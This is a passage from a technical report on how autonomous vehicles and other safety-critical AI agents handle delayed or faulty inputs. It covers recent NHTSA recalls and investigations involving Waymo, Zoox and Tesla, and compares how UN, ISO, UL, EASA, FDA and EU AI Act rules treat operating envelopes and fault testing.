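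The recall covered up to 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the event, Waymo narrowed what it calls the approved scope of operation. It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. These measures restricted where the cars could go but did not change what they did on reaching water. According to the filing, the final remedy was still in development, and NHTSA (2026) told Waymo to submit an amended report describing it.

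A simple pre-release test could have revealed this fault. Testers could have injected a "flooded lane ahead" detection at a range of speeds and checked whether the car stopped. They would not have needed to simulate realistic water, because the car had already recognised the danger. A test only on slow streets might have missed the fault, since the filing limits it to higher-speed roads.

The test would also have needed to include harmless puddles. FOX 7 Austin reports that in early May a Waymo blocked traffic at water that human drivers in the next lane crossed without trouble. A car that stops for all standing water would pass every flood test but be a nuisance, or a hazard to the traffic behind it.

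Waymo had a similar problem with construction zones on freeways. It restricted freeway driving, changed the software and expanded remote staff support, then began to resume service on 25 June 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In November, California barred Waymo's robotaxis from state freeways. The state said three had driven into restricted construction zones, as The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* recounts. Waymo then filed a further recall over closed freeway lanes, with the remedy still in development. A company can restrict an envelope in a day, but it needs to run new tests at the old boundary before it widens the envelope again.

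### Smoke without cones

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke at a fire in Las Vegas. It braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, and nobody was hurt. The emergency crew put cones across two of the three lanes only after a remote operator had guided the vehicle back out.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes a defect in Zoox's software, which may not detect and respond to heavy smoke. Zoox first narrowed the envelope by strengthening the operational measures that keep its cars away from active fires. On 15 July it released new software to all 105 vehicles. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026) lists that update as the remedy. Neither document states how thick the smoke must be before the car should stop, so an outsider can't check the new limit.

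Zoox found no other event of this kind, so normal driving had given the company little warning. A staged test with smoke and no cones could have shown the fault. With cones in place, the car might have stopped for the cones and passed, and the testers would have attributed the stop to smoke detection. When a condition usually comes with several warning signs, testers should remove the signs one at a time to see which of them the agent relies on.

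A week before the recall, the regulator's head said there was a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

### Alerts that came too late

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system, so its fallback is the driver. It relies only on cameras. Since 2021 the cars have had software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the image and to warn the driver.

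NHTSA opened an inquiry into this software in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, in March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. It also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

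When the fallback is a human, the margin is calculated in seconds instead of milliseconds. Suppose a car travels at 30 m/s, the software needs 1 s to recognise fog, the driver needs 2 s to respond, and the car can brake at 7.5 m/s². The car covers 30 m during recognition, 60 m during the driver's response and 60 m during braking, or 150 m altogether. If a stopped vehicle becomes visible only at 80 m, the warning process has to start at least 70 m before the vehicle comes into view.

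NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for most of the figures in this sum, including the times from an obscurity coming into view to the system recognising it, from detection to the alert, and from the alert to the system disengaging. It also asked for the system's detection range in fog, smoke and glare, and for the reasons behind a 2024 update that changed the alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. If a less noticeable alert adds a second to the driver's response, the car travels another 30 m, and testing the software alone would not reveal that delay.

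Tesla has changed the monitor, starting work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. There is less sign that Tesla has changed the envelope itself, which must include a visibility limit before the monitor can enforce one. The agency's letter quotes a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, saying the system "can operate in all conditions".

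A pre-release test could have revealed late or missing alerts, because glare, fog and dust are easy to find or stage. The tester would mark when visibility fell below the limit in recorded drives, run the detector on them and measure how much later the alert came. Testing the driver's response requires people in a simulator or on a closed track.

The inquiry covers about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 questions. In October, Digital Trends (2026) published an overview of the inquiries that reported no outcome.

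### A fleet that asked for help all at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped in the road at dark junctions. Waymo said a few days later that its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a surge of these requests, and the backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion.

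This is a delayed input, although the late message came from a person. The fallback probably worked well when one car needed it and became slow when hundreds needed it for the same reason. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 20 staff take 30 s to answer each request, so they give 40 answers a minute, and each car needs an answer after every 2 minutes of driving. A car on its own waits 30 s. If 300 cars are in the blackout, each gets an answer every 7.5 minutes and stands still for 5.5 of them.

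Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This widens the envelope in which the cars drive without human confirmation. The change needs its own tests, because some of those confirmations may have prevented a crash.

Two tests could have exposed the backlog, which a test of one car at one dark signal would have missed. One is to delay the remote staff's answer by between a few seconds and ten minutes, and record where the car waits and what it blocks. The other is to simulate the whole fleet encountering dark traffic lights at once, with the number of remote staff who would actually be on duty.

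## What standards and regulators ask for

After testing an agent, writing its envelope and checking its fallback, a developer usually has to convince someone else that the evidence is good enough. The table compares the main texts on four points that matter to a tester.

| Text | Declared envelope? | Tests with late or faulty inputs? | A number? | Who judges? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules on automated driving | Yes | Failure situations, in general terms | No | Approval authority, where the country has one |
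| ISO 21448 | Yes | Conditions that mislead a working system | The developer sets it | The developer, or whoever relies on its work |
| UL 4600 | Yes | The safety case must deal with faults | No | An independent assessor |
| European aviation guidance on machine learning | Yes, for the system and the learned part | Robustness in adverse conditions | None for the learned part | The aviation authority |
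| US rules on insulin controllers | Intended use, plus specifications for connected devices | Yes, for lost communication | For the glucose sensor only | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Conditions of use, in the instructions | Resilience to errors and faults | The developer sets it | The developer or an outside body, depending on the product |

None of these texts specifies a maximum observation age, how long a sensor freeze the agent must tolerate, or how many fault-injection runs to perform.

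### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules in Geneva adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. The forum placed identical rules under two treaties, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Members of the 1958 treaty accept one another's approvals, so a maker with approval in one country can sell the vehicle in the others without further checks. The 1998 treaty, which includes the United States and China, has no such arrangement, and each member decides how much of the text to adopt.

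The 1958 version is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, which started a six-month period for objections. The rules take effect when that period ends in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the members object. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), says the United States will almost certainly not write the text into its own regulations.

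Under the draft that Sidley describes, the manufacturer must state the operational design domain (ODD) of the automated driving system (ADS), including roads, weather, lighting and traffic. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The requirements for driving behaviour contain no figures; one is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafting group's co-chair explained in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

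The rules do cover faults. In comments to NHTSA, the consumer group Consumer Reports (2026) noted that the draft considers performance in normal, critical and failure situations, and at the edge of the operational design domain (ODD). A proposed amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to describe how each driving feature responds to failures, for example through redundancy or a fallback, and to document the limitations of each simulator. Pausing while the agent computes is one such limitation.

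Manufacturers still choose how long a camera freeze to test and how many times to test it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, complained that manufacturers must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without any guidance on how many scenarios are "sufficient". Under the draft, authorities may run their own confirmatory tests but don't have to, and the Alliance thinks the draft doesn't define the test scenarios precisely.

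The EU's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires manufacturers of driverless vehicles to explain how their design achieves "safe operation under fault conditions", select failure scenarios and state their acceptance criteria. National approval authorities, or technical services working for them, assess the result.

This regulation comes closest to setting a number for overall safety. An annex to the original version gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but lets the manufacturer justify a different measure. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence through driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, or almost seven years for a fleet of 1,000 vehicles each driving 12 hours a day. The target also doesn't help a tester decide whether the car should survive a freeze of half a second or two seconds.

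### Hazards without a broken part

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though every component works as designed, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian in low sun. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics. Late data can fall under either standard. If a damaged cable delays the images, the cause is a fault, which ISO 26262 covers. If the camera, network and computer all meet their specifications but together take too long for the car's speed, the hazard falls under ISO 21448. A team that assigns the two standards to separate groups should check that one of the groups has tested the total delay.

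ISO 21448 sets out what to analyse but leaves the acceptance criterion to the developer. *When and How Severely* (2026), for example, tests a driving model under increasing disturbance and records the level at which the error in the planned path first exceeds a 15% budget, a figure chosen for the paper. That level then serves as a limit on the operational design domain (ODD) under one clause of the standard and as a triggering condition under another. Two scenarios, overtaking and stopping at a signal, had the same threshold but very different shares of severe errors, so the paper proposes recording both the threshold and the share of severe errors in the envelope.

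Targets that developers set can conflict. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives the example of a component that detects whether a car is inside its operational design domain (ODD). The component must be right at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. If it classifies ten times a second, it makes 360,000 classifications in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 3,600 errors. The ten-hour limit is much stricter, and showing with 95% confidence that the component meets it would take about 30 hours without an error.

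UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists topics the case must address, including faults. The standard sets no pass mark for the vehicle's performance. An independent assessor checks whether the safety case's argument is complete and whether the evidence supports it.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) gives an example of such an argument, for automated trucks that run between depots. The main claim is that a truck leaving its ODD does not cause unreasonable risk. The supporting claims are that the truck measures the relevant conditions correctly, recognises that it has left the ODD, and then manoeuvres to a safe state. For the freight-yard tractor, tests of the age check, the detection time and the brakes would support these three claims. If nobody had tested a frozen picture with a fresh timestamp, a reader could see that the claim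 about measurement lacked evidence for that fault.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024 and proposed more formal specifications in November 2025. An applicant has to define the learned component's operating conditions and verify that the trained model is robust "in adverse conditions". The applicant proposes the conditions and the measures, and EASA decides whether they are adequate.

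The concept paper would not cover many of the agents in the earlier tests. It covers only systems that assist or work with a person and whose models are trained by supervised or unsupervised learning. A drone that flies itself using a policy trained by reinforcement learning meets neither condition.

The joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write technical standards for aviation, has a similar gap. The committee was formed in 2019 and had published only a statement of concerns and a taxonomy by August 2025, when their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) described the project to US regulators. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a separate report, targeted for June 2027, on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

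Certification guidance for large aeroplanes sets a target for the whole aircraft, expecting a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the zero-failure rule, testing would need three billion failure-free hours to support that rate at 95% confidence. Engineers instead combine parts that fail independently, such as a learned controller, a monitor and a conventional backup. This combination is much less effective if all three depend on the same delayed sensor.

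### Insulin dosing

The clearest legal requirement to test how a system handles interrupted data is in US rules on software that adjusts insulin automatically. The FDA's regulation for interoperable glucose controllers requires measures that keep treatment safe when communication with a sensor or pump is "interrupted, lost, or re-established after an interruption". The maker must provide test results showing that the system correctly handles and logs critical events during the interruption, and must specify the performance of any sensor that may supply the controller with data.

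The regulation doesn't set the length of the gap. Much of the evidence has to be "appropriate, as determined by FDA", so a maker that tests a ten-minute gap must explain why ten minutes is long enough.

A related regulation for glucose sensors sets numerical accuracy requirements. For readings below 70 mg/dL, the maker must calculate the share that are within 15 mg/dL of a laboratory blood measurement. The lower 95% confidence bound on that share must exceed 85%. With 200 independent readings, about 179 (89.5%) would have to be that close, and a smaller sample would need a higher share.

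This rule limits delay indirectly. At the rate of fall in the earlier insulin example, a ten-minute-old reading counts as a miss even if it was perfectly accurate when taken. But the sensor could still pass if such rapid falls were rare in the study, so the controller needs its own tests with old readings.

The FDA also accepts simulation for part of the evidence. In 2008 it accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padua, with 300 virtual patients, as a substitute for animal trials of automated insulin dosing, though human trials still follow. Testers can hold the simulated sensor at a high reading for an hour while the pump keeps dosing, which would be unethical with a real patient. The virtual patients differ in how they respond to insulin, but testers have to add realistic sensor and radio faults themselves.

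In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance for AI-enabled devices in general. It recommends that makers describe the device's inputs, intended setting and limitations, and plan how to detect falling performance after release. FDA guidance is not binding, unlike the two regulations on glucose devices.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", whether these occur inside the system or in its surroundings. Article 13 requires instructions that state the levels of accuracy and robustness "against which the high-risk AI system has been tested and validated" and describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could change them. An envelope entry like the tractor's would supply much of this information.

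The phrase "as resilient as possible" gives a tester no point at which to stop. Article 9 is more useful because it requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The developer picks the threshold but must do so before testing, and so cannot choose a safety budget after seeing which one the agent meets.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The original date for high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new ones:

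| Type of high-risk system | New date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed uses, which include safety components of electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products under the EU safety laws in section A of the Act's first annex | 2 August 2028 |

An agent that helps run a power network would usually fall in the first row, and its developer would assess compliance itself. Products in the second row generally follow the assessment procedure in the safety law that covers them, which involves an outside body for riskier products. Cars and aircraft come under a different section of the annex, so Articles 13 and 15 don't apply to them directly, but EU lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they write new rules for those sectors.

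The delay gives standards bodies time to write the details. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a developer that follows the official standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. If those standards specify fault tests, they will matter more to a tester than the wording of Article 15.

### Fixed tests or safety cases

Regulators could settle much of this uncertainty by prescribing numerical tests. Every maker would face the same conditions, and an outsider could check the result. For example, an earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping models a competent driver who takes 0.4 s to perceive a risk and another 0.75 s to start braking. The new global rules also require systems to reach the level of "a competent and careful human driver", but the draft gave no way to measure it.

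Consumer Reports and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation both objected to this, although they disagree about much else. Consumer Reports wants objective criteria and an independent check, so that safety cases don't become "unreviewed self-attestations". The Alliance wants measurable requirements because US vehicle safety standards must by law have them, and because makers there certify their own vehicles. It opposes a review before release and argues that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft proposes.

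The objection to a fixed severity is that the right severity depends on the task. The car in Liu and colleagues' work tolerated far more delay behind a braking vehicle than when an obstacle emerged close in front of it, so a single delay limit would be too lax for the second situation or needlessly strict for the first. Makers can also tune an agent to a published test, and the test will miss hazards its writers didn't foresee. A safety case can address the hazards of a particular vehicle and cover the monitor and fallback along with the agent.

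Its weakness is that the developer selects the evidence. In GS and colleagues' tests, doubling the safety budget alone made the same simulated car look about four times safer. A reviewer needs time and skill to spot such a choice and question it.

Some governments are combining the two approaches. China is preparing a mandatory national standard that adds standardised test scenarios to the global framework (王, 2026, *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*). According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA plans guidance on safety cases and verification methods, and comments on these topics are open until July 2027.

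The rule for glucose sensors seems a good model because it fixes the measure and the confidence level but not the design. For delayed inputs, a regulator could require every developer to measure how old each observation is when the action takes effect, test up to the largest age the monitor permits, and report a 95% upper bound on the failure rate at that age. The permitted age would still depend on the vehicle, its speed and its brakes. Developers could still fit the test to the task, and reviewers could compare their results.
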